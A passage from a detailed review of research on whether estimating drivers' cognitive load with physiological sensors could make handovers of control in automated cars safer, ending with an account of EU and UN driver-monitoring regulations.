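Other reviews give mental load a larger role. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) concludes that tasks other than driving tend to lengthen takeover time, especially when they are cognitively demanding. It also warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) argues that mental load and spare capacity affect takeover quality more than awareness of the surroundings does. One study it cites found that awareness before the takeover had no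 significant effect on quality, but mental stress made it worse. Because stress is not the same as load, this finding supports the argument less than it seems to.

Mental load probably affects takeovers, but less reliably than looking away or holding something does. A camera can already detect a driver who is reading or holding a phone, so body sensors would be worth adding only if they helped in the remaining cases, such as the contract call, where the effect on the takeover is smallest and least certain.

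### Practised and unpractised responses

Johan Engström, a researcher on driver behaviour, and his colleagues proposed the cognitive control hypothesis to explain uneven results of this kind. It holds that mental load impairs responses that require deliberate control but not automatic ones. A response becomes automatic through repeated practice in situations where the same cue always calls for the same action. For example, experienced drivers brake automatically for an obstacle that grows rapidly in their view. They need deliberate control when the situation is new or when the right action depends on several things at once.

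The driver on the contract call might therefore brake for a stopped lorry about as quickly as anyone else, but take longer to work out which side of the cones to pass while another lorry is merging. Most new owners have also had little practice at taking over. If the hypothesis is right, a call should interfere less after a hundred takeovers than after two. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues shows faster takeovers after a single earlier one, but it does not show that practice reduces the effect of load.

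Experiments by Zeeb and colleagues, summarised by Du and colleagues, provide more direct support. High cognitive load lengthened reaction times and lowered takeover quality when drivers had to steer, but not when they had to brake. Steering around an obstacle usually involves more choices than braking. But it also needs more visual and spatial attention, so multiple resource theory could explain the same result if the loading task needed that attention too.

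Either explanation is a problem for a load monitor. The same level of load could be harmless before one takeover and dangerous before another, so the car would need information about what the driver was about to face.

### Memory, arithmetic and directions

The kind of thinking may affect takeovers as well as the amount. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues compared n-back tasks, counting backwards and a spoken puzzle about directions. The 42 drivers appear to be the same ones as in the earlier analysis of load and sleepiness. Each received 21 takeover requests in a simulated Level 3 car, with 10 seconds before the automation switched off. They had to leave the motorway at an exit, avoid an accident or slow down for fog.

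The researchers related takeovers to each driver's NASA-TLX rating, from 1 to 21, instead of to the difficulty the experimenters had set. Takeover time rose with rated load, and it rose more steeply for counting backwards than for the memory tasks, with a difference of 0.07 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12).

The analysis suggests that this difference is 0.07 seconds for every point of rated load, although the paper's discussion treats it as a fixed delay of 0.07 seconds, which would be trivial. If counting and an n-back task each raised a driver's rating by 9 points, counting would add about 0.6 seconds more to takeover time than the n-back task would. At 110 km/h, the speed limit in the experiment, a car covers 19 metres in that time. Working out a revised price during the contract call could therefore delay a takeover more than remembering what the client said, even if both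 felt equally hard.

Load had a different effect on takeover quality. Drivers drove 0.21 metres a second slower after the takeover for each extra point of rated load, or about 7.5 km/h slower for a 10-point rise. Acceleration also fell slightly, but the paper calls this measure sideways acceleration in one place and forward acceleration in another. Load had no significant effect on steering or lane position. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower speed as caution, with drivers compensating for having less spare capacity. It is hard to call these takeovers worse, because slowing down is sensible in fog but could be dangerous on a fast motorway with traffic behind.

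For each additional point of rated load, RMSSD fell by 1 ms and skin conductance level rose by 0.07 µS. Heart rate did not change significantly. Pupil area differed between a spatial task and no task but did not vary with rated load. The researchers recommend that monitoring systems stop treating high load as a single state. That seems right, but the associations with body signals are fragile, since none remained significant in the analysis that corrected for sleepiness.

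### A pedestrian and a crashed car

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation, which is closer to the contract call. In a simulator, 38 drivers with an average age of 28 took over while doing nothing else, having a natural conversation or doing a spoken 2-back task. Under each condition, every driver met two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stopped vehicle that blocked the left lane.

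The table gives averages calculated from the published statistical models. Takeover duration here is the time from the driver's first input until the car either stops or passes the hazard. Total braking is the speed lost through braking during that time.

| Measure | Pedestrian, no task | Pedestrian, conversation | Pedestrian, 2-back | Crashed car, no task | Crashed car, conversation | Crashed car, 2-back |
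| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration (s) | 15.1 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Total braking (m/s) | 21.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Rated mental demand | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Number of skin responses | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Skin responses per minute | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Skin conductance level (µS) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
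| RMSSD (ms) | 195 | 197 | 187 | 210 | 233 | 172 |

With no task, drivers took about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed car than with the pedestrian. They also braked more gently and varied their speed less. Neither the conversation nor the 2-back task significantly affected how long drivers took. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard, more than mental load, determines how a takeover goes.

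The study supports that conclusion only in part, because its measure of duration leaves out reaction time. Suppose one driver touches the brake after 1 second and another after 4, and both then take 9 seconds to pass the crashed car. Both durations are 9 seconds, although the second driver was much less ready. Load is most likely to matter in those first seconds, while the driver works out what is happening. The simulator also recorded the car's motion and the driver's inputs only once a second, which is coarse for timing a first response.

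The results don't rule out an effect of load, even on duration. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-back task with the pedestrian runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer. Azimi and colleagues also excluded takeovers without a valid clearance of the hazard. If some of those were collisions, the analysis left out the worst takeovers.

Part of the 6.5-second difference probably comes from the scenarios. Drivers could steer past the stationary crashed car in one movement, whereas stopping or waiting for a pedestrian takes longer however alert the driver is. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier in the session, as Azimi and colleagues acknowledge, so drivers had more practice by the time they reached the crashed car.

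Load did change some aspects of driving. When the hazard was a crashed car, drivers lost about a third less speed through braking if they had been talking or doing the 2-back task. Speed and braking were also steadier after a conversation than the separate effects of the conversation and the hazard would predict. The smaller loss of speed could mean that drivers drove more smoothly or that they slowed too little. The paper does not report time to collision, which would help distinguish the two.

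### Was doing nothing the harder task?

Unexpectedly, drivers reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the 2-back task than with no task, and thought they had performed better. They also had fewer skin responses with either task than without one. Azimi and colleagues give two explanations. Watching an automated car may be demanding because the driver has to stay alert for a rare event while having nothing to do, and the 2-back task may have given drivers something to focus on. Alternatively, drivers who expected a takeover may have neglected the task and watched the road.

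Differences in recording length may account for the skin results without either explanation. The number of responses fell with both tasks, but the number per minute did not change significantly. Dividing the average number by the average rate suggests that the recordings lasted roughly 90 seconds with no task and 45 to 50 seconds with either task, whichever hazard followed. A longer recording contains more responses even if the driver's arousal is the same. The total area under the responses also fell with both tasks, but it grows with recording time as well. Skin conductance level and the average size of the responses did not change significantly. The drops in number and total area are therefore poor evidence that load lowers arousal.

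The ratings are harder to dismiss. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover and rated the whole scenario, so a difficult takeover could have raised the rating for a quiet drive. Underload might then contribute, because a driver whose attention had drifted would find a sudden pedestrian more demanding. But attention usually drifts over many minutes of monotony, and 90 seconds is a short time to become bored. Drivers with no task also did not take significantly longer to clear the hazards, which they might have done if they had been less ready.

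The other explanation, that drivers dropped the 2-back task, is easier to test. If they did, their answers should have become less accurate or stopped as the takeover approached. Azimi and colleagues recorded video to check that drivers were doing the tasks but do not report 2-back scores. Dropping the task would explain why it felt easy, but not why it felt easier than having no task.

The researchers also measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light through the forehead. Mental effort usually raises it. Compared with the pedestrian scenario with no task, blood oxygen was lower when drivers had been talking before the pedestrian appeared and when they had been doing the 2-back task before the crashed car. The other combinations did not differ significantly. If underload were the explanation, the pattern should have been similar for both hazards. The paper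 also suggests a conflicting explanation, that doing two things at once limited the brain's ability to supply more oxygen. The two explanations would call for opposite responses from a car, because one implies that the driver was short of mental capacity and the other that the task relieved boredom.

Vasta and Biondi describe mixed findings on how common underload is. Some studies report unhelpfully low workload in partial automation, while others report workload similar to manual driving. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, drivers took over best after conversation, followed by texting, then monitoring the road, and worst after a task of finding errors. This evidence does not yet justify encouraging phone calls, but a car should not treat a driver as ready just because they have nothing else to do.

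### Heartbeats and pupils around the takeover

Azimi and colleagues found no overall effect of task or hazard on RMSSD, but their values look doubtful. With no task, RMSSD averaged 195 ms before the pedestrian hazard, almost five times the 40 ms that Huang and colleagues recorded in their simulator, also with no task. RMSSD varies widely between people, and the two groups wore different sensors, so a comparison with one other experiment cannot prove an error.

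However, the method makes an error likely. The drivers wore a pulse sensor on the wrist, and the researchers rejected a recording only if neighbouring beat intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds. At 75 beats per minute, one missed beat produces a jump of only 0.8 seconds, and even three in a row produce a jump of 2.4 seconds, which would pass the check. In otherwise clean data, two separate missed beats a minute would raise the measured RMSSD from its true value of about 31 ms to about 190 ms.

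If missed beats dominated the results, RMSSD would mostly reflect how well the wristband was working. For the crashed car alone, RMSSD was lower during the 2-back task than during conversation, which would happen if memory work suppressed the vagus nerve. But people also move their hands and breathe differently when they talk, and either could have raised RMSSD during the conversation.

Pupil size can be misleading in a similar way. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 37 drivers look for mistakes, chat, text or monitor the road before taking over. The drivers rated looking for mistakes as the most demanding activity and monitoring as the least. But their pupils were larger when they were monitoring or chatting than when they were texting or looking for mistakes, so a system that relied on pupil size would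 have ranked monitoring as more demanding than looking for mistakes. The lighting in the room was constant, but pupils also narrow when the eyes focus on something close, and a screen can be brighter than the simulated road.

### Predicting the takeover before the request

Du and colleagues tested prediction more directly, by training models on signals recorded before each takeover request and scoring their predictions of the takeover that followed. They pooled data from two simulator experiments on university students, with 828 usable takeovers by 129 people. The drivers did a visual n-back task on a tablet for about 90 seconds before the request. In one experiment, the task alternated between 1-back and 2-back, so memory load changed while the amount of looking and tapping stayed the same. The automation switched off at the moment of the request, which is harsher than Level 3 is supposed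 to be.

An eye tracker followed the drivers' gaze, a sensor on the ear lobe measured the pulse, and electrodes on the left foot measured skin conductance. The models also took as input whether there was oncoming traffic, whether the driver would have to change lanes, and how much warning the car would give.

The researchers labelled a takeover "bad" if it led to a collision or if any one measure was extreme, such as a reaction time or peak acceleration more than two standard deviations above average. By this definition, 109 takeovers were bad and 719 were good. They tested each model on drivers who were not in its training data, and a random forest did best. Signals from the last 3 seconds before the request worked at least as well as signals from longer windows.

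| Information given to the random forest | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation, gaze, heart and skin | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| Situation and gaze | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| Gaze, heart and skin | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Situation only | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| None, always answering "good" | 86.8% | 46% |

Always predicting "good" would have been more accurate than using any of the models, because most takeovers were good. But it would have missed every bad takeover, so F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy here. The 46% figure is correct if F1 is averaged over the two classes, which is the only interpretation consistent with the paper's other numbers.

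The full model's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it caught about 40 of the 109 bad takeovers and gave about 60 false alarms. About 40% of its warnings were right, which is much better than chance because only 13% of takeovers were bad, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the bad ones.

Most of the useful information came from the situation. Traffic, manoeuvre and warning time alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, while gaze, heart and skin signals alone gave 56.3%. Adding gaze to the situational data barely changed F1 but raised accuracy by 6 points. Then adding heart and skin signals raised both scores by 2.5 points. Azimi and colleagues likewise found that the hazard mattered more than the task. However, information about the situation may not be available to the car in advance. It could be for mapped roadworks, but probably not for a sensor failure or a swerving vehicle.

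The three features the model relied on most all measured brief skin responses, but they may not have tracked mental load. The heart measures were at a disadvantage because a 3-second window contains only three or four heartbeats. Du and colleagues also scaled the features across the whole group, so differences between people remained in the data. The model could have learned that drivers who sweat more, perhaps because the simulator makes them nervous, tend to take over badly. That would still help with prediction, but it would not show whether a particular driver is less ready during a phone call than a minute earlier.

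Models without any body sensors are hard to beat. Du and colleagues describe one by Braunagel and colleagues that predicted low or high takeover quality in 81 drivers from the complexity of the situation, the type of task and glances at the road. Its accuracy was 79% and its F1 score was 77%. The two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, because the groups defined a bad takeover differently. Reading and monitoring are also easier to tell apart than two difficulty levels of one task. The model by Gold, Happee and Bengler accurately predicted takeover time, time to collision and crash probability in 729 takeovers from five further experiments, from inputs such as traffic density, time budget and the driver's age.

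*EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance* uses brain signals from 72 drivers, who each responded to eight takeover events. The quality of each takeover was judged from video. The model had 480 EEG features and at most 576 takeovers to learn from, so a convincing test would have to use new drivers. It would also have to compare predictions from EEG with predictions from traffic information alone.

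*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how physiological signals are linked to takeover performance, which a prediction model doesn't necessarily explain. The study apparently used the same 42 drivers as the study of task types. It applied structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships between variables at once, to signals from the two minutes before each takeover request. The drivers also rated their workload and their trust in the automation.

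No body or eye signal predicted takeover time or quality directly. The signals were related to takeover only indirectly, through workload and trust, and these relationships were weak. An increase of 1 standard deviation in the heart measures went with a decrease of 0.101 standard deviations in workload, and an increase of 1 standard deviation in workload went with an increase of 0.202 standard deviations in takeover time. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of the heart measures on takeover time of −0.02. The largest indirect effect was that of eye movements, through workload and trust together, at 0.056. If that were a simple correlation, eye movements would account for about 0.3% of the variation in takeover time.

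Higher rated workload was linked to slower takeovers but not to worse ones, and slower takeovers were no worse than faster ones. Drivers who trusted the automation more took longer to respond but then handled the car more smoothly. Even a perfectly accurate load estimate might therefore not have predicted which drivers in this experiment would drive badly after taking over.

These estimates are tentative, partly because the model assumes straight-line relationships and could miss others that a random forest can find. Averages over two minutes may also miss changes just before the takeover request. The model falls slightly short of one of the paper's own criteria for an "acceptable" fit, with a comparative fit index of 0.931 against a minimum of 0.95. Skin conductance was unrelated to workload in this analysis but rose with rated load in the study of task types, so the results depend partly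 on how researchers combine the measures.

Existing data allow a more decisive test. The Swiss recordings that Meteier and colleagues published include heart, skin and breathing features from the 120 seconds before each takeover situation, for drivers who were counting backwards and drivers who were not. The files also record when each driver reported understanding the situation and then took control. Researchers could check whether the signals predict slow understanding, the stage where load should cause the delay, and whether they still do among drivers doing the same task.

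## What could the car do with the estimate, and how accurate must it be?

How accurate the load estimate must be depends on what the car does with it and how often the car acts on it. An estimate that is often wrong could still be good enough for deciding whether to put a phone call through, but not for deciding whether to stop on a motorway.

### Five responses and their errors

The *Review of European Human Factors Research on Adaptive Interface Technologies for Automobiles* lists several ways to adapt a car's interface to the driver's load. The car can lock out information, prioritize messages, slow them down or hold them until an easier stretch of road. An automated car has more drastic options. The table starts with the response for which a false alarm does the least harm.

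| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of missing high load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back a phone call | The driver gets the call late | The phone rings during a difficult merge, as it would in any car |
| Simplify the display | The driver loses some information | The display adds to the load |
| Ask for control earlier | The driver gives up the automation sooner than necessary | The driver gets the usual warning, which may be too short |
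| Refuse to engage the automation | The driver has to steer for no good reason | A driver who is thinking about something else has to supervise the car |
| Slow down or stop | A vehicle behind may hit the car | The car hands control to a driver who may not cope |

Even the mild responses have drawbacks. *In-Vehicle Interface Adaptation to Environment-Induced Cognitive Workload* (2022) raises the possibility that removing information from the display would itself distract or irritate drivers.

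Refusing to engage the automation could make things worse when the alarm is correct, because it leaves an overloaded driver steering by hand. A driver's failure to touch the wheel or pedals after a takeover request is better evidence for stopping than a load estimate. The car needs to slow down in that case, regardless of the estimate.

### Holding back calls and messages

The idea of acting on estimated load is more than twenty years old. *Reducing drivers' mental workload by means of an adaptive man-machine interface* (Piechulla, Mayser and colleagues, 2003) described a demonstrator car that, without telling the driver, sent incoming calls to voicemail when estimated load passed a threshold. The researchers tested it in a field experiment and called the results promising. According to He and colleagues, load was lower when the filter was on.

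The car estimated load from a map, sensors that monitored the surrounding traffic, and its own motion, without using any body signals. It could have held back a new call at the roadworks, but it could not directly detect that the contract call was already occupying the driver.

Kohlmorgen, Dornhege and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance in a Real Operating Environment*, used body signals from drivers on a public highway. Seventeen people aged 20 to 32 drove at about 100 km/h in daytime traffic, steering themselves and wearing 32 EEG electrodes. Every 7.5 seconds they heard the German word for "left" or "right" and pressed a button on the matching index finger. In alternate two-minute blocks they also did a second task, either counting down silently in steps of 27 or following a recorded book while a newsreader talked over it.

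After a first session, the software chose the electrodes, frequency band and window length that worked best for each driver and task. In the second session, it stopped the spoken words whenever it detected high load, as a car might hold back its messages.

The detector was more than 70% accurate for 11 of the 17 drivers during the counting task and for 8 during the listening task. Chance accuracy was 50%. The chapter by He and colleagues gives the accuracies as 91.8% and 95.6%, but those figures are for the best single driver.

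Only the last 11 drivers tried the system that stopped the words. On average, they reacted significantly faster than in the first session, and only drivers whose load the software detected poorly reacted more slowly. Kohlmorgen and colleagues point out that reacting 100 milliseconds sooner shortens the stopping distance at 100 km/h by 2.8 metres.

The braking comparison is overstated. The system removed the words that fell in the hard periods, when drivers reacted slowly, so the average reaction time would have improved even if nobody had reacted faster. The result does show that the detector often picked the right moments, which is enough for a call filter, but not that a driver would brake sooner. The drivers also had to stay silent, so the EEG didn't include the muscle activity that a real conversation would add.

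### Takeover requests that adapt

Few experiments have tested adaptive takeover requests, and those described here set the warning in advance instead of adjusting it to a live estimate of load. Umpaipant (2024), in *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request*, tested 41 drivers in a simulator. Drivers in the adaptive group got a mild alert when they had no other task, and a longer, louder one when they were typing on a phone. The mild alert was a half-second tone with the message "STAY VIGILANT!", and the strong one came with the message "TAKE CONTROL!". Other drivers always got the mild alert or always the strong one. The adaptive group's alert depended on the assigned task, so the experiment shows what adaptation might achieve if the car never misjudged the driver.

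The abstract credits adaptive alerts with cutting response times by about 1.75 seconds compared with static alerts. That figure actually compares two conditions within the adaptive group, typing with the strong alert and no task with the mild one. These are the average takeover times:

| Group | Mild alert | Strong alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 4.15 s | 2.83 s |
| Always the same alert | 3.28 s | 3.05 s |

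The adaptive group improved so much partly because it was slow with the mild alert. Practice may also have helped, since typing always came in the third and fourth drives. Across all the drives, Umpaipant found no significant difference in performance between the adaptive group and the others.

Five of the six collisions happened in the adaptive group, four of them after mild alerts. Six collisions are too few for a firm comparison, but they illustrate a risk. If a car gives milder warnings to drivers it classes as attentive, a driver whose high load goes undetected gets a weaker warning than an ordinary car would give. Always using the strong alert avoids this, and drivers did not find it very annoying. Azimi and colleagues cite a journal article by Umpaipant and others as evidence that such alerts improve takeovers. If the article reports the same experiment, the evidence is weaker than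 they suggest.

A car could also use the estimate to decide how early to ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 drivers nine takeovers each in a simulator, always with 7 seconds' warning. The takeovers combined three levels of traffic with a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task that used the drivers' eyes and hands. Nobody crashed. The n-back level affected the shortest time to collision, but not how hard drivers braked or steered. Traffic affected all three, so a car that adjusted its warning time to the traffic alone might get much of the benefit.

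After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues turned the answers into a rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s (if the prediction is 3 s or less) or + 5.30 s (if it is more)

The rule came closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. It has an odd consequence, however. A driver who should need 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one who should need 3.5 seconds gets only 8.8. A straight line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the same answers has no such jump:

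preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

The drivers never experienced an adapted budget, so the experiment shows what they wanted but not whether it would have improved their takeovers. The check also appears to have used the same drivers who supplied the preferences, and their measured takeover times instead of predicted ones, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, compared takeover time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in 37 drivers, and two positions for the visual warning in 29. They recorded gaze and EEG and used the results to propose strategies, such as a longer budget for non-urgent takeovers in complex surroundings, but did not test them live. None of these experiments shows whether a takeover request that responds to measured load makes takeovers safer.

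### How often would an alarm be wrong?

Angkan and colleagues published CL-Drive partly to help developers build alarms for overloaded drivers. Suppose such an alarm makes one decision every 10 seconds, and load is high 10% of the time. Suppose also that the alarm detects 76% of high-load windows (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 76% of the others (its specificity). The best two-class accuracy for new drivers in CL-Drive was 76%, but applying it equally to both kinds of window is an assumption, as is the 10% figure.

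An hour contains 360 windows, of which 36 are high-load and 324 are not:

- correct alarms: 0.76 × 36 ≈ 27
- false alarms: 0.24 × 324 ≈ 78
- share of alarms that are correct: 27 ÷ (27 + 78) ≈ 26%

The driver would get a false alarm about every 46 seconds, and the system would miss nine high-load windows an hour. Most alarms would be false because high load is rare. In the experiment by Kohlmorgen and colleagues, load was high half the time, and at that rate 76% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

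A developer can raise the threshold, so that the alarm sounds only for extreme readings, or require several windows in a row to agree. The table shows the effect of each change. The threshold figures assume that readings at both levels of load follow normal distributions with the same spread. The figures for three windows assume that each period of high or low load lasts much longer than 30 seconds.

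| Rule | High-load windows detected (of 36) | False alarms an hour | Correct share of alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One window, 76% specificity | 27 | 78 | 26% |
| Higher threshold, 95% specificity | 15 | 16 | 48% |
| Higher threshold, 99% specificity | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Three windows agree, independent errors | 16 | 4 | 78% |
| Three windows agree, correlated errors | 24 | 50 | 33% |

The causes of error tend to last, which weakens the case for requiring three windows to agree. If a warm cabin or a loose electrode makes one window look like high load, the next will probably look the same. If errors were independent, the chance of three false readings in a row would be only 0.24³, or 1.4%, and requiring three windows would look like the best choice. The last row instead assumes that a false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another and that correct detections persist to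 the same degree, which removes most of the benefit.

Correlated errors come in runs, so a car that sounded an alert only once per run would interrupt the driver about 10 times an hour instead of 50. The driver might find that more tolerable, but the estimates would still be wrong for a minute or more in each run.

Kohlmorgen and colleagues used two thresholds instead of a count. Their detector switched to "high" only above the upper threshold and back to "low" only below the lower one, and kept its previous output in between. This prevents flickering and made the detector substantially more reliable, but it cannot correct an error that lasts for minutes.

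The car can also reduce false alarms by checking the estimate less often. If two phone calls come in an hour, the original detector would wrongly hold one back about every 2 hours and 20 minutes, which many drivers could probably accept. A system that could slow the car at any moment could do so wrongly 324 times an hour. Limiting it to one false slowdown in 1,000 hours would require a specificity of about 99.9997%. At that specificity, the same detector would catch only about one high-load window in 1,000.

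### A minute of signal and seconds to act

Longer windows give steadier estimates, but those estimates lag behind changes in the driver's load. Suppose the contract call begins 15 seconds before the takeover request, and RMSSD, the measure of beat-to-beat variation, drops at once from 31 to 13 ms, as in the earlier invented example. At the request, three quarters of a one-minute window would still come from before the call. Averaging the squared differences over that window gives an RMSSD of about 27 ms, close to the relaxed value. The estimate would fall halfway only about 35 seconds after the call began.

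Other signals, such as skin conductance, respond faster, though not instantly. Kohlmorgen and colleagues let their software choose EEG windows of 10, 15 or 30 seconds, and it used 10 seconds in 82% of cases. Shorter windows made detection clearly worse. They also excluded roughly the first 10 seconds after each change of task from the accuracy figures, because the detector could not yet have responded. A takeover with a time budget of 7 to 10 seconds would be over by then.

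A load estimate can therefore describe the driver's state before a takeover request, but it can hardly track changes during one. It could help the car choose when to request a takeover, if the car knows early enough that it will need one. Giving the driver 3 more seconds at 100 km/h means detecting the problem 83 metres further away. That is feasible for mapped roadworks but not for sudden events, and Liang and colleagues limit their rule to takeovers without severe time pressure. In an emergency, the car could brake gently while requesting the takeover, which would give every driver more time and require no load estimate.

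### What safety engineers need from an input

The international standard ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a crashed program. A second international standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers danger that arises when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It also covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.

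Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation occurs and how easily those involved could control it. These ratings determine whether the hazard is assigned a safety integrity level, from A to D (the strictest), or needs only ordinary quality management. A wrongly delayed phone call would probably need only ordinary quality management. Needless hard braking on a motorway would rank much higher, and any sensor that could cause it would have to meet stricter requirements. For level D, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. A consumer headband whose Bluetooth link sometimes drops for 30 seconds is poorly suited to a system that can trigger hard braking.

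Signals that are wrong but look plausible are more dangerous than a dropped link, which is easy to detect. Umpaipant had drivers wear a wristband and found that, during takeovers, the heart rate it reported became unusually smooth and then often fell suddenly. The likely cause was wrist movement, and Umpaipant discarded all the heart data. Software that checked only for missing or impossible values might have accepted those readings and reported that the driver was calm during a takeover. A second sensor of a different kind would help, as would measuring how well the device touches the skin.

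The car also needs a safe default for when it has no usable signal. Treating a missing signal as low load would be dangerous. Treating it as high load would mean early requests, or no automation at all, whenever the driver forgot the headband. A better default would be a fixed time budget long enough for a driver under high load. The estimate could lengthen this budget but never shorten it, so a missed high-load state would leave the driver no worse off than in a car without the sensors. However, the car could never use a low reading to give an alert driver a longer stretch of automation.

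The 78 false alarms an hour in the example come from a detector that has no fault, so they fall under ISO 21448. Developers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, search for conditions that distort the estimate, such as sleepiness or talking, and show by testing that the remaining risk is low enough. Kohlmorgen and colleagues took one such precaution by dropping any electrode whose signal differed broadly between high and low load below 6 Hz or above 20 Hz, because such differences suggest eye movements or muscle activity rather than brain activity.

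To show with 95% confidence that false slowdowns occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one. CL-Drive contains at most about nine and a half hours of rated driving.

### Would drivers relax because the car watches them?

A driver who believes the car will step in when they are overloaded may take a call they would otherwise decline. Psychologists call this kind of response behavioural adaptation, and it would count as foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448 if it made the car less safe.

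Extra warning time may have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment with two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred 7 seconds between the first and second warning, but gave more attention to their other activities when the interval was 9 seconds. Drivers who learn that the car warns them earlier when they are busy may use the extra seconds to continue what they are doing.

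A rough calculation shows how much adaptation would cancel the benefit. It again assumes that load is high 10% of the time and that the system detects 76% of it. If every detection removed the danger completely, drivers would have to be under high load about 42% of the time before the undetected part (24% of 42%) matched the original 10%. That much adaptation seems unlikely. But if a detection only halves the danger, which is more realistic for a held call or a longer time budget, the benefit disappears once load is high about 16% of the time, which would take only six more minutes of absorbing conversation in each 100 minutes of driving.

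The design could discourage this. A dashboard symbol that showed the driver's load as "low" would encourage drivers to treat it as permission, whereas a system that holds back calls without announcing it gives them less to rely on. Hiding the estimate also has a drawback, since the *Review of European Human Factors Research on Adaptive Interface Technologies for Automobiles* stresses that an adaptive system should match the driver's understanding of how it works. Drivers might also react in the opposite way and stop wearing the sensors after a week of false alarms.

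The studies by Kohlmorgen and colleagues and by Umpaipant each tested drivers in a single visit, which is too short for habits to form. A useful trial would install the system in people's own cars for several months, switch it on for only some drivers, and compare how often the two groups make calls and how they take over from the automation.

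## What do rules and current cars require?

New cars in the EU have to monitor their drivers. The rules concern where drivers look, whether they are holding the wheel and whether they seem awake, and none requires a car to measure cognitive load. The driver on the contract call, with eyes open and on the road, would pass almost every check.

### The EU distraction warning

A distraction warning became compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2024 and for all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, as the European Commission confirmed in *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The car must warn a driver who keeps looking into a zone low in the cabin for longer than:

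- 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above
- 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above.

Manufacturers can allow another 1.5 seconds in conditions that they have declared make the system less reliable.

The zone lies below a plane that slopes 30 degrees down from the driver's eyes. By default it excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. A screen 70 cm ahead of the driver is therefore in the zone only if it is at least 40 cm below eye level. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues that a system meeting only this minimum would be "virtually useless" because touchscreens and phone holders are often higher. This is harsh, since the rule covers a driver texting in their lap, but the geometry supports his point about high screens.

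The annexes of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) allow but do not require manufacturers to add warnings based on cognitive distraction. In the recitals, the Commission explains that it limited the rule to "long visual distraction" because drivers vary widely and the technology was immature. It also commits to adopting further requirements by July 2027 and lists cognitive distraction among the subjects to investigate. The UN adopted a similar regulation in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes it as also aimed at visual focus.

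The official spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard. The driver stares at points such as their own knee, the gear shifter and the glove box, and the car fails if it repeatedly misses one. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms, but the check sets no limit on them. The check would not test a warning for cognitive distraction.

The distraction warning may also switch off automatically while the car is steering and controlling its speed, if the automation has suitable driver monitoring of its own. Two UN regulations set out what that monitoring must do.

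### Hands and eyes at Level 2

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. In the original version, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, the car must check the driver's hands and gaze. It must ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds without hands on it, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. For a driver who looks away and does not look back, these are the latest times at which the car must respond:

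| Time since looking away | Response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 180 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control | 470 m |
| 18 s | Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

Unlike the EU distraction warning, this regulation counts a long look at the dashboard as looking away, wherever the screen is. It also requires a way to check on a driver who has given no input for a long time, such as a drowsiness check. But the driver on the contract call could talk for an hour without triggering a request to look at the road.

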